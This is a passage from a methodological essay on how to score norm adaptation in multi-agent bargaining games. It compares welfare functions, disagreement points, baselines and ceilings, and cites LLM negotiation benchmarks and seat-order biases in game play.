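Adding a function to the set can raise a score but never lower it. The fair coin scores 0.9 when the set contains only the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, and 1 when the Nash function is added. Under the smaller set, agents that alternate between the concerts, as some LOLA agents did, would score 0.9 even though they follow a reasonable norm.

A large enough set makes every efficient outcome score 1. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, work with a family of functions called generalised p-means. For two players with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the p-mean is

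((x₁^p + x₂^p) / 2)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average of the two payoffs, which ranks outcomes as the utilitarian function does. As p approaches 0, it becomes the square root of the Nash product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smaller payoff. In the concert game, the best outcome moves along the whole frontier from (2, 2) to (4, 1) as p rises from minus infinity to ½. If the set contained the entire family, every mixture of B and S would score 1, and the score would only measure how far a pair falls short of the frontier. An experimenter may want that, but has to fix the set before seeing the results.

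Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio of policies that together come close to the optimum for every p up to 1. In the concert game, a portfolio of two policies, "always B" and "always S", comes within 6% of the best p-mean for every such p. This is only an illustration in a very simple game, but it suggests that an adaptive agent may not need a long list of norms to do reasonably well by many standards of fairness.

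Scoring each outcome by its lowest fraction instead of its highest favors compromise. S then scores 0.8, the coin 0.75, and B 0.5. No outcome scores 1, and the best available mixture, with B in two rounds out of seven, scores 0.86. Norm adaptation addresses the failure to coordinate on any defensible norm, and the highest fraction is the better measure of whether two agents avoided that failure. The lowest fraction is suited to finding outcomes that people with different standards could all accept.

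### Averaging before or after scoring

Suppose half the pairs in an experiment always choose B and the other half always choose S. If the experimenter scores each pair and then averages the scores, the result is 1. Averaging the payoffs first gives (3, 1.5), which scores 0.9. The experimenter could also score every round separately, as the illustration below shows for the utilitarian and egalitarian set.

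| | Score each round, then average | Score each pair, then average | Average all payoffs, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pairs always B, half always S | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Every pair alternates between B and S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three options in reinforcement learning with several objectives, and notes that they agree when the function is linear (a weighted sum) but can disagree otherwise. The utilitarian function is linear. The egalitarian function isn't, but player 2 gets no more than player 1 in either concert, so here it equals player 2's payoff. Each function on its own therefore gives the same answer in either order, 0.9 for the utilitarian and 0.75 for the egalitarian. The whole difference between 1 and 0.9 comes from choosing the most favourable function separately for each pair.

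In other games, the order of averaging and scoring matters even for a single welfare function, and the bias can go the other way. In the symmetric concert game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every pair has an egalitarian score of 2, the smaller payoff. If half the pairs end at each outcome, averaging the payoffs first gives (2.5, 2.5), which has a score of 2.5.

Mertens and colleagues argue that whether to average outcomes before or after computing welfare depends on how people experience those outcomes. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average cost and speed, so averaging first makes sense. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about that one result. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for averaging first whenever the aim is fairness, because maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment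 when the welfare function is non-linear.

This argument is persuasive when the same parties collect the payoffs in every run. But in cross-play, different pairs represent different owners, who never share their payoffs. If half the pairs ended at (5, 0) and half at (0, 5), the average would be an equal (2.5, 2.5), although every pair left one player with nothing. For norm adaptation, it is better to average over the rounds and repeated episodes of each pair, score that pair, and then average the scores across pairs. NormalizedScore fits this order, since Stastny and colleagues define it for a pair of policies and compute welfare from each player's expected total reward.

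### Changing the units

Dividing by the largest attainable gain removes any scale that the two players share, because doubling all payoffs changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The division does not help when only one player's payoffs are rescaled. Tripling player 2's payoffs turns (4, 1) and (2, 2) into (4, 3) and (2, 6). Like multiplying them by four, this reverses both the utilitarian choice (the sums are now 7 and 8) and the egalitarian choice between the two concerts (the minimums are now 3 and 2). The Nash products for B, S and the coin become 12, 12 and 13.5, so their order and the normalised fractions stay the same.

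NormalizedScore has the same problem as the functions in its set. With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, S still scores 1 after the change, but B falls from 1 to 0.88 and the coin rises to 0.94. B falls because the best egalitarian outcome is now a mixture with B in four rounds out of five, which gives both players 3.6. An experimenter could therefore lower the score of agents that choose B without changing their behavior.

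Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, found the same effect in the price of anarchy, a standard measure of inefficiency that divides the best attainable welfare by the welfare at the worst equilibrium. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium, but it raises the utilitarian ratio from 3/2 to 13/8, while the Nash ratio stays at 9/4.

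According to *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026), welfare functions differ in the comparisons between people they require. The sum requires that a one-point gain mean the same for everyone. The smaller payoff requires that absolute levels be comparable as well. The Nash product requires neither, as long as it multiplies each player's gain over a reference outcome. The paper gives the example of two electric cars that share a limited charging capacity. The conventional rule for picking an equilibrium charges both cars the same price for capacity and splits the capacity evenly. Tripling one car's costs on paper raises its share to 66%, so an owner who can misreport costs would have a reason to exaggerate them.

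Sometimes, however, the scale of the payoffs is informative. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable, but a rule that ignores scale must treat the case as if both valued it at $50. When payoffs are valuations in money, their sum is the economic surplus. This supports using the sum in price negotiations such as those of Zhang and colleagues. The points in the concert game have no such meaning outside the game.

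One remedy is to divide each player's gains by the most that player could gain. In the concert game the maximums are 4 and 2, so B becomes (1, 0.5), S becomes (0.5, 1) and the coin becomes (0.75, 0.75), which makes the game symmetric. All three outcomes now score equally on the utilitarian function, and the coin scores highest on the egalitarian and Nash functions, so the disagreement over fairness is gone. Most asymmetric games would stay asymmetric after this division, but the example shows that part of the disagreement in the original game rests on treating the two players' points as comparable. The division also makes the ethical assumption that each player's best outcome matters equally.

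Formal principles don't settle which function to use. In the comparison by Stastny and colleagues, the Nash function passes the test of rescaling but violates resource monotonicity, the principle that nobody should end up worse off because the payoffs of some outcome increase. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies both but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the ranking of two outcomes shouldn't depend on a third. The egalitarian function satisfies resource monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives but fails the test of rescaling.

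### Choosing the disagreement point

The score also depends on what counts as zero. Stastny and colleagues chose the following disagreement outcomes.

| Environment | What represents failed cooperation | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Both players defect | −3, −3 |
| Iterated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | The players choose different concerts | 0, 0 |
| Coin Game | Both players grab every coin as fast as they can | 0, 0 |
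| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Each player punishes the other by keeping all coins from being collected | 0, 0 |

Earning zero represents a different kind of failure in each game. In the Coin Game, two selfish players earn zero because the points they gain by grabbing coins cancel out the points they lose when their partner grabs theirs. In the asymmetric bargaining version, players earn zero under perfect punishment, when they wait instead of taking even their own Disagreement coins. Two players who gave up on cooperation and collected those coins would earn more than zero, so their score would count as partial cooperative success. If the experimenter used that outcome as the disagreement point instead, the same pair would score 0.

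The concert game also has a plausible alternative to (0, 0) as the disagreement point. Player 1 can secure an average of 4/3 points, whatever player 2 does, by choosing B with probability 1/3. Player 2 can likewise secure an average of 2/3 by choosing B with probability 2/3. The table below uses these amounts for illustration and applies the utilitarian and egalitarian functions to the players' gains over them.

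| Outcome | Score with (0, 0) | Score with (4/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose S | 1 | 0.67 |
| Shared fair coin | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Permanent mismatch | 0 | −0.67 |

S loses its perfect score because player 1 now gains only 2/3 of a point there, while player 2 gains 4/3. An egalitarian who looks at gains would prefer a mixture that gives both players 10/9. Permanent mismatch scores below zero because each player could have done better by ignoring its partner and randomising.

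This calculation measures gains before applying the egalitarian function. If we instead take the smaller payoff first and then subtract the disagreement value, S still scores 1. The two methods give the same result when the disagreement point is (0, 0), but otherwise the second method can give absurd results with the Nash function. Suppose mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma pays (−1, −1) and mutual defection pays (−3, −3). When the players start to cooperate, the product of their raw payoffs falls from 9 to 1, although both are better off. The product of their gains rises from 0 to 4. The appendix to the 2021 paper defines the Nash and egalitarian functions in terms of gains, and experimenters should use that version whenever the disagreement payoffs aren't zero.

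Researchers can also easily define a disagreement point and then set it to zero for convenience. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) tested language models on a version of the board game Diplomacy in which countries earn points by keeping fewer military units than their territory supports. They define Nash welfare as a product of gains over disagreement points, but set the disagreement points to zero in the experiments. A country can earn points by disarming without any agreement, so some of the welfare attributed to cooperation may come from points that players would have earned anyway.

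### Several functions, a Nash product or each player's gain

An experimenter who doesn't want to combine welfare functions can report them side by side, as Liu and colleagues did for AgenticPay. They also rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on non-price terms, so that each further improvement in delivery time, for example, counts for less.

| Model | Sum of shares (maximum 1) | Smaller share (maximum 0.5) | Nash product (maximum 0.25) | Nash product with diminishing returns |
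|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

The models rank in nearly the same order under all three welfare functions. Only the two weakest models switch ranks, and their scores on the smaller share and the Nash product are almost tied. The assumption about diminishing returns has a larger effect, since it moves Claude ahead of Gemini.

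The choice of welfare function matters for norm adaptation because the functions conflict when agents have to choose between efficient outcomes, as they do in the concert game. This conflict is easy to miss in AgenticPay, where most contracts fall well short of the frontier, so a better negotiator can improve the outcome for both sides and raise all three scores at once.

Reporting several welfare functions together can also show whether a group does well at one member's expense. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, re-examined a benchmark in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. A deal can pass with five parties in favour, so the group could do well even if the sixth does badly. To detect this, they used the egalitarian and Nash functions alongside the sum, and found that all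 three largely followed the same pattern during the negotiations.

The Nash product gives a single number without assuming that the players' units are comparable. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) defends it for this reason, but acknowledges that it can disregard lasting differences between people and allocate resources at random in one-off decisions. The product is also zero for any deal in which one side gains nothing, so it cannot distinguish such a deal from no deal. The product and its square root rank all outcomes identically but give different percentages. If both players get half of what they would get at the Nash optimum, the pair scores 25% on the product and 50% on the root. Mukobi and colleagues plot the root, and a study that reports recovered welfare should state which one it uses.

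The least committal option is to report what each player gained. Zhang and colleagues do this for the agent they test, and give it a negative score for a deal at a loss. A study of norms needs the figure for both players. These two numbers can't rank B against S, but readers can use them to calculate any welfare function they like. They can't infer which norm a pair followed from a NormalizedScore of 1.

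Each player's gain may be enough to show whether adaptation helps. Stastny and colleagues argue that replacing a fixed-norm agent with an adaptive one whose set includes the original norm leaves neither player worse off. In the concert game, moving from permanent mismatch to S takes the players from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and moving to B takes them to (4, 1). Both players gain either way, so welfare rises under the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash functions. The size of the improvement depends on the function used. The move to S recovers 80% of the largest possible sum, but 100% of the largest possible minimum.

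## Choosing the fixed-norm baseline and the ceiling

With a score chosen, an experimenter can express the effect of adaptation in two ways. The welfare gap is the difference in score between adaptive and fixed-norm agents under the same conditions, meaning the same game, partner, seat and number of rounds. The recovered share compares that gap with the room for improvement:

recovered share = (A − B) / (C − B).

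Here A is the adaptive agents' score, B is the baseline score without adaptation, and C is the ceiling, the score for full success. If fixed-norm agents score 0.2, adaptive agents score 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, the welfare gap is 0.4 and the recovered share is 50%.

Adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change the share, because the constant cancels in both subtractions. An experimenter who scores outcomes by the sum of payoffs therefore gets the same share whether they measure payoffs from zero or from the disagreement point. Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number doesn't change the share either. The choice of B and C does have a large effect, as the 2021 results show.

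### Results from the concert game

The working draft by Stastny and colleagues gives the average payoffs of fixed-norm tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric concert game across 40 training runs. The last column converts these payoffs to a NormalizedScore for illustration, using the utilitarian and egalitarian functions.

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | NormalizedScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
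| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| One of each, whichever player has which norm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two utilitarian agents lose about 3% of their score when they are trained separately, while agents with mismatched norms lose all of it. With the adaptive agents that Stastny and colleagues introduced, average payoffs came close to the Pareto frontier whenever the two agents' norm sets overlapped. Coordination failed only when the sets had no norm in common.

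The recovered share nearly equals the adaptive score here, because the baseline is zero in both seat assignments and every matched pair scores close to 1. For example, a pair that mismatches once in 20 rounds and then coordinates would score 0.95. It would recover 95% of the loss if the ceiling is 1, and 98% if the ceiling is 0.97, the score of the separately trained utilitarian agents.

### Results from the asymmetric Coin Game

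The scores are less regular in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. The table gives the NormalizedScore that Stastny and colleagues report for each pair of norm sets, with player 1's in the rows and player 2's in the columns, as in the working draft's payoff tables.

| | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 adaptive (both norms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
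| Player 1 inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Player 1 adaptive (both norms) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian player 1 and an inequity-averse player 2 score only 0.12. With the norms swapped, the pair scores 0.92, more than two utilitarian agents score together. This is probably because player 1 earns more from the Cooperation coin, so an inequity-averse player 2 takes Disagreement coins, and a utilitarian player 1 punishes it for doing so. A utilitarian player 2 has no reason to take those coins, so player 1 has nothing to punish.

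The benefit of adaptation differs just as widely. When a utilitarian player 1 faces an inequity-averse player 2, making player 1 adaptive raises the score by 0.79, from 0.12 to 0.91. When the norms are swapped, the same change lowers the score by 0.07, from 0.92 to 0.85. Making player 2 adaptive instead raises the score by 0.57 in the first mismatch and 0.03 in the second.

Two adaptive agents score 0.91, which is 0.39 above the average of the two mismatched pairs (0.52) and about 0.21 above the average of all four fixed-norm pairs (0.70). The four pairs with exactly one adaptive agent average 0.85, so by these simple averages the first adaptive agent produces most of the improvement.

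Making an agent adaptive can also lower the score of a pair that already shared a norm. Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, but the score drops to 0.69 if player 2 becomes adaptive. This seems to conflict with the argument by Stastny and colleagues that neither player loses when an agent adds norms to its original one. If these scores are shares of the largest possible total payoff, as one would expect for two utilitarian agents, then the total fell and at least one player lost. Perhaps the adaptive agent sometimes mistook a utilitarian partner that played imperfectly for an inequity-averse one and changed norms needlessly. The published table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences, such as 0.03 or 0.04, could be noise.

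### One result, many recovered shares

The next table shows the recovered share for four baselines and three ceilings, using the score of two adaptive agents, 0.91. All the shares are illustrations based on the published scores.

| Baseline | Ceiling: average matched pair (0.885) | Ceiling: best matched pair (0.95) | Ceiling: theoretical optimum (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation (0) | 103% | 96% | 91% |
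| Worst mismatched pair (0.12) | 103% | 95% | 90% |
| Average mismatched pair (0.52) | 107% | 91% | 81% |
| Average of all four fixed-norm pairs (0.70) | 114% | 84% | 70% |

The same agents in the same game can recover from 70% to 114% of the loss, depending on the baseline and ceiling. The share can exceed 100% when the ceiling is the average over matched pairs. That average gives equal weight to utilitarian pairs (0.82) and inequity-averse pairs (0.95), but two adaptive agents may settle on the inequity-averse norm more than half the time. If they lost nothing while searching for a norm, they would reach 0.91 by following the inequity-averse one in about 70% of episodes.

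The share becomes meaningless when the mismatched pair outscores the matched one. Suppose player 1 starts out inequity-averse, faces a utilitarian player 2, and then becomes adaptive. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.85. Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, so with that pair as the ceiling, the recovered share is (−0.07) / (−0.10), or 70%. The loss looks like a success because both the numerator and the denominator are negative. If the ceiling is instead the best matched pair, which scores 0.95, the share is −0.07 / 0.03, or −233%.

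A small gap between the ceiling and the baseline also magnifies noise. A change of 0.01 in the adaptive score moves the recovered share by about one percentage point when the gap is 0.83, but by 33 points when it is 0.03. Averaging shares across conditions therefore gives the most influence to the conditions with the smallest gaps, which are the least informative. With 0.95 as the ceiling, making player 1 adaptive gives a recovered share of 95% in one mismatch and −233% in the other, for an average of −69%. Averaging the scores first gives 0.52 without adaptation and 0.88 with it, so the recovered share is 84%.

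Experimenters are safer treating the welfare gap as the main result and publishing A, B and C separately for each partner and seat. The recovered share is a useful summary if the ceiling exceeds the baseline by more than the margin of error and the experimenter calculates the share from averaged scores.

### What the fixed-norm agents would have done

The mismatched pair is the natural baseline for measuring how much adaptation repairs the damage from normative disagreement. But its score depends partly on how harshly the fixed-norm agents punish each other. The original tit-for-tat algorithm punishes by playing selfishly, which is milder than the punishment Stastny and colleagues used. With selfish punishment, the worst mismatch in the Coin Game would probably have scored above 0.12, and adaptation would have gained less than 0.79.

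Stastny and colleagues also prove that, in a class of repeated games, harsh punishment can keep payoffs low for the rest of the game when the agents' norms differ. Each agent follows its own norm until its partner departs from it once, then always takes the action that most limits the partner's payoff. Agents with the same norm still maximise their welfare function, but mismatched agents each eventually receive no more than the other can hold them to. An experimenter can therefore use harsh punishment to produce a very low baseline, and a large welfare gap, without changing what the agents consider fair.

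A baseline can also be too mild because the norms barely differ. LOLA, the learning method without an explicit welfare function, mostly produced egalitarian behavior in the asymmetric Coin Game. To allow a comparison, Stastny and colleagues applied the label "utilitarian" to the agents that came slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Pairs with different labels failed only slightly more often than pairs with the same label, as expected of agents that mostly agreed. Before using a mismatched pair as the baseline, an experimenter should check in self-play that the two norms lead to clearly different outcomes.

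Averaging over all fixed-norm pairs is more practical for estimating what a company gains by deploying an adaptive agent when it doesn't know its partner's norm. Some partners will share the agent's norm anyway, so the baseline is higher and the gain smaller. The average of 0.70 in the Coin Game weights all four pairs equally, but the right weights depend on which partners an agent is likely to meet.

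LOLA agents in the concert game form such a mixture without anyone assigning the norms. In the working draft, agents that trained together averaged payoffs of (2.69, 1.34). Stastny and colleagues then drew 40 random pairs from different training runs, which averaged (1.30, 0.70), about half the combined payoff of agents that trained together. This is between the payoff from full coordination and the zero that mismatched tit-for-tat agents receive.

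A more demanding baseline is the best single fixed norm. In the Coin Game, an inequity-averse player 1 outscores an adaptive player 1 against all three kinds of partner, by 0.92 to 0.85, 0.95 to 0.91 and 0.95 to 0.91. A utilitarian player 2 averages 0.87 against the two fixed-norm partners, compared with 0.82 for an adaptive player 2. If player 1 earns more from the Cooperation coin, the best fixed norm for each player is the one that favors its partner, so always conceding did better on this score than adapting. A designer might not know the best norm before deployment, or might know it and not want to concede. But without this comparison, researchers could credit adaptation with a gain that always conceding would also have produced.

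The least demanding baseline is no deal. It credits adaptation with everything the agents could already achieve, including the 0.70 that fixed-norm agents average in the Coin Game. It can serve as the zero point of a score, but it is a poor baseline for measuring adaptation unless fixed-norm agents end up with nothing, as they do in the concert game.

### A random acceptable deal

In negotiations over several issues, nearly every pair of language models reaches some agreement, so comparing their agreements with no deal is uninformative. A better baseline is a deal drawn at random from all those both sides would accept. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculated this baseline exactly.

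Li and colleagues created 40 scenarios, each a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues, and each issue has five possible levels. Each side has a private table of points that add up to 100, and rejects any deal worth less than 30% of its maximum. Two of the issues allow profitable trades because the sides weight them differently, one is a direct conflict, and one matters little to either side. On the fifth, the compatible issue, both sides want the same level and only have to discover that they agree. There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible packages, so the researchers could score every one and find the joint maximum and the full Pareto frontier.

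Li and colleagues had agents from two model families negotiate each scenario four times. They swapped the models between seats, and either told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully or let them misrepresent those priorities. Of the 160 negotiations, 96.2% ended in agreement, after about six turns on average.

| | Negotiated deals | Random acceptable deal | Difference in points (95% interval) |
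|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% | −3.7 (−5.1 to −2.4) |
| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.9) |
| Compatible issue settled at the best level | 23.4% | 24.8% | −1.5 (−8.0 to 5.6) |

The agents lost less joint value than random choice would have, but they were no better than random at reaching the frontier or at settling the issue they agreed on. Dishonesty explains little of the loss, which was 19.5% when agents had to be truthful and 21.6% when they could mislead, a difference within the margin of error.

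The agents obtained 79.5% of the joint maximum when measured from zero, but they closed only about 15% of the distance from the random deal to the maximum (3.6 of 24.1 points). Even this may overstate their performance, because the 20.5% loss covers only completed deals. Counting the six failed negotiations as zero, for example, reduces the agents' average to 76.5% of the maximum, barely above the random deal's 75.9%. Crediting the failures with the parties' walk-away values would put the average a little higher.

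A random deal does well here partly because the walk-away values exclude the worst packages. Stricter walk-away values would usually raise the baseline further, so studies that use this baseline should state their walk-away values. The baseline is no use in the concert game, where only the two matching outcomes are acceptable. Both score 1, so a random acceptable deal would be perfect. The difficulty in that game is coordinating on the same outcome, and even players who toss separate coins do so more often than mismatched fixed-norm agents.

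Li and colleagues also tested how well the agents understood each other. They froze the transcripts and asked a single model 2,880 questions about them, changing one thing at a time. In the negotiator's position, the model identified the partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, and recognized the compatible issue 36.9% of the time. An uninvolved reader of the same transcript identified the top priority about as often (53.8%), so having taken part gave no advantage.

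The reader's own interests had a large effect on its accuracy. When Li and colleagues gave the uninvolved reader a table of points with the same priorities as the partner's, it named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. With the same transcript but an inverted table, it did so 51.6% of the time. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and labeling the partner as senior or junior made no difference. The model correctly predicted what the partner believed about the negotiator 72.5% of the time, although the partner's beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than they understand the preferences behind it.

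Deals were only slightly better when the model's understanding of the partner was more accurate. The loss was 20.0% in the half of the negotiations with the more accurate understanding and 21.3% in the other half. This is a correlation, and Li and colleagues measured understanding only after the deals were made.

None of these agents had an assigned fairness norm, so the audit does not show how much of the 20.5% comes from normative disagreement. Some of it certainly doesn't, because settling the compatible issue at the wrong level makes both sides worse off, and no standard of fairness recommends that. An agent could adapt perfectly to its partner's norm and still lose this value.

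### Three possible ceilings

Using the theoretical optimum as the ceiling counts losses of this kind as room for improvement. In the Coin Game, matched pairs average 0.885 instead of 1, because even agents with the same norm play imperfectly. If adaptive agents did exactly as well as the average matched pair, they would have removed all the damage from mismatched norms. But with an average mismatched pair as the baseline and 1 as the ceiling, their recovered share would be only 76%. The theoretical optimum is a good ceiling for judging how well agents bargain overall, and it has the advantage that no agent can exceed it.

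Pairs with matched norms better indicate what the agents could achieve if they agreed about fairness. The two agents in each pair should come from separate training runs, as the adaptive agents and their partners do. Stastny and colleagues chose their training settings by how well agents performed with the partners they trained with, so self-play scores are likely to be inflated. In the concert game, utilitarian agents total 4.98 points in self-play and 4.84 in cross-play. Using the self-play score as the ceiling would count a loss from separate training as a failure to adapt.

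The matched pair should also follow the norm that the adaptive agent has to match. In the Coin Game, the ceiling is 0.95 when the adaptive agent's partner is inequity-averse and 0.82 when the partner is utilitarian. With these ceilings, making player 2 adaptive recovers 81% of the loss (0.57 of 0.70) when player 1 is utilitarian, and all of the loss when player 1 is inequity-averse, although that loss is only 0.03.

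A third ceiling comes from telling the adaptive agent its partner's norm. The announcement protocol in the working draft by Stastny and colleagues does this in the concert game by having both agents reveal their norm sets before play. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

| | Player 2 utilitarian | Player 2 inequity-averse | Player 2 has both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
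| Player 1 inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 has both norms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When norms are announced, two fixed-norm agents that disagree still get nothing, but an agent with both norms follows its partner's norm from the first round. If the same agent scores lower without the announcement, the difference is the welfare lost while working out the norm from the partner's behavior. The other two ceilings don't isolate that loss.

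For two flexible agents, this ceiling is 1 if the experimenter scores each episode before averaging, but 0.9 if they average the payoffs first. The adaptive score and the ceiling must use the same order of averaging, or the share could exceed 100% because of the averaging alone.

A language-model agent that knows more about its partner may not do better. In the car-sale experiment by Cosentino and colleagues, for example, knowing the other side's priorities improved completed deals but did not reliably raise the average once failures were included. An experimenter therefore has to measure the informed condition's score before using it as a ceiling.

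### Both seat assignments

In an asymmetric game, "one utilitarian and one inequity-averse agent" describes two different experiments, depending on which agent is player 1. A study of the Coin Game that only used the utilitarian agent as player 1 would find that making player 1 adaptive gains 0.79, while a study that only used the opposite arrangement would find a loss of 0.07. The average gain, 0.36, describes neither case, so a report needs to include both figures alongside it.

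Game theory gives a reason to expect such differences. If each norm prescribes an equilibrium and player 2 follows its own norm, player 1 can do no better than to follow that norm too. The same holds for player 2, so in a mismatch neither player can get more than the partner's norm would have given it. In the concert game, a utilitarian player 1 can get at most 2 per round from an egalitarian player 2, who can get at most 1, so their total is at most 3 of the possible 5 points. With the norms swapped, the limits are 4 and 2, which are already the most these players can get in the game, so the argument adds no further limit. A mismatch must therefore lower the total payoff when each player follows the norm that favors itself, but may lower it only a little when each follows the norm that favors the other.

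Stastny and colleagues state a tighter limit, the smaller of a player's payoffs under the two norms, and apply it to every mismatch. Their equilibrium argument doesn't support this when each player's norm favors the other player. For example, an egalitarian player 1 might choose S at first and switch permanently to B if its partner chose B. This strategy is compatible with an egalitarian equilibrium, because an egalitarian partner would gain nothing by triggering the switch. Against a utilitarian player 2 that always chooses B, this player 1 would earn 4 in every round after the first, above the stated limit of 2.

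Language models add seat effects unrelated to payoffs or norms. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families in 50-round games of Battle of the Sexes, with 10 repetitions for each of the 12 ordered pairings of different models. Player A prefers Opera and player B prefers Football, and each prompt correctly showed the payoffs from that player's side.

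When the models answered without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on Opera, whichever model was player A. The study's standard measure, distance from the nearest equilibrium, does not detect this, because both concerts are equilibria and coordinating on either gives a distance of zero. The sum of payoffs would not detect it either in a symmetric version of the game.

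Opera was also the first action in the prompt, so the models may have favored either player A or the first option. The second explanation is plausible. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the smallest model's internal processing on six games with the neutral labels Circle and Square, and the pattern depended on which label came first, not on the structure of the game.

Either explanation would confound a study of norm adaptation. An adaptive model in player B's seat that keeps choosing Opera appears to have recognized and accepted its partner's norm, but it may just be choosing the first item on a list. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to swap the seats and the order of the actions independently, which makes four versions of every pairing.

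Seat effects can also change with the prompt. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, player A gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds when larger models answered directly. When the models reasoned step by step, the advantage moved to player B in 11 of 12 pairings. An experimenter therefore can't measure the seat effect once and subtract it from later results.

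### Tests of norm adaptation since 2021

No later experiment appears to have placed norm-adaptive agents in a bargaining problem with partners that follow different fixed norms and measured the welfare recovered. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a related study of agents from the Melting Pot contest, which tests social behavior in groups of artificial agents. It discusses how well agents follow conventions, but a convention need not involve any disagreement about fairness.

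The closest work is *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), in which agents use experience to choose among welfare functions. The paper starts from a weakness of LOLA and similar methods, which assume that the partner will adjust to whatever the agent does. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both drive straight on and crash.

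The remedy, Welfare Function Search, lets each agent choose among three aims: maximize its own reward, maximize the smaller of the two agents' rewards, or minimize the difference between them. Over repeated episodes, the agent tries different aims, records how much reward each brought it, and chooses the more successful ones more often. When two such agents played chicken, both abandoned the selfish aim, mixed the other two, and reached equal outcomes instead of crashing. Against a simple learner that only improves its own reward, an agent using the same method settled on the selfish aim.

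These agents adapt, but the baseline is a pair of selfish agents, so the gain comes from giving up selfishness rather than from settling a disagreement about fairness. The Tandem Game, another of the games, shows the difference. Two selfish agents receive −30 each, while two agents that maximise the smaller reward receive 0 each. A mixed pair, in which one agent maximises the smaller reward and the other minimises the difference between the two rewards, also receives 0 each. The mismatch between these two standards of fairness doesn't lower either agent's reward in this game, so norm adaptation has no loss to recover.

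## Choosing the games and the partners

In the Tandem Game, mismatched standards of fairness caused the players no loss, so adaptation had nothing to recover. The same agent will therefore show a small benefit from adaptation in an experiment with many games of this kind and a large benefit in one without them. The choice of partners has a similar effect, since an adaptive agent can only resolve a disagreement if it can follow its partner's norm.

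### Games where the norms disagree

Varying one payoff in the concert game, a, shows when there is welfare for adaptation to recover. The players get (a, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. In the original game, a = 4.

| Value of a | Bargaining problem? | Utilitarian choice | Egalitarian choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | No, both players prefer S | S | S |
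| Between 2 and 3 | Yes | S | S |
| Above 3 | Yes | B | S |

When a is between 2 and 3, player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S, but the utilitarian and Nash norms both select S. The utilitarian norm switches to B only when the total payoff from B, a + 1, exceeds the total from S, which is 4. The Nash norm also changes at a = 3. If a shared coin selects B with probability p, the product of the average payoffs is (2 + (a − 2)p)(2 − p), which is highest at p = 0 for any a up to 3 and at p = (a − 3)/(a − 2) above that. Selfish players might still fail to coordinate at a = 2.5, but players who follow any of these three norms would not.

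To illustrate the effect on the results, suppose player 1 is utilitarian, player 2 is egalitarian, and the experimenter draws *a* uniformly at random from a range. A perfect adapter then replaces player 1 and follows player 2's norm from the first round. The table gives NormalizedScores based on the utilitarian and egalitarian functions.

| Range of a | Partners whose norm the agent can follow | Fixed-norm score | Adaptive score | Welfare gap | Recovered share |
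|---|---|---|---|---|---|
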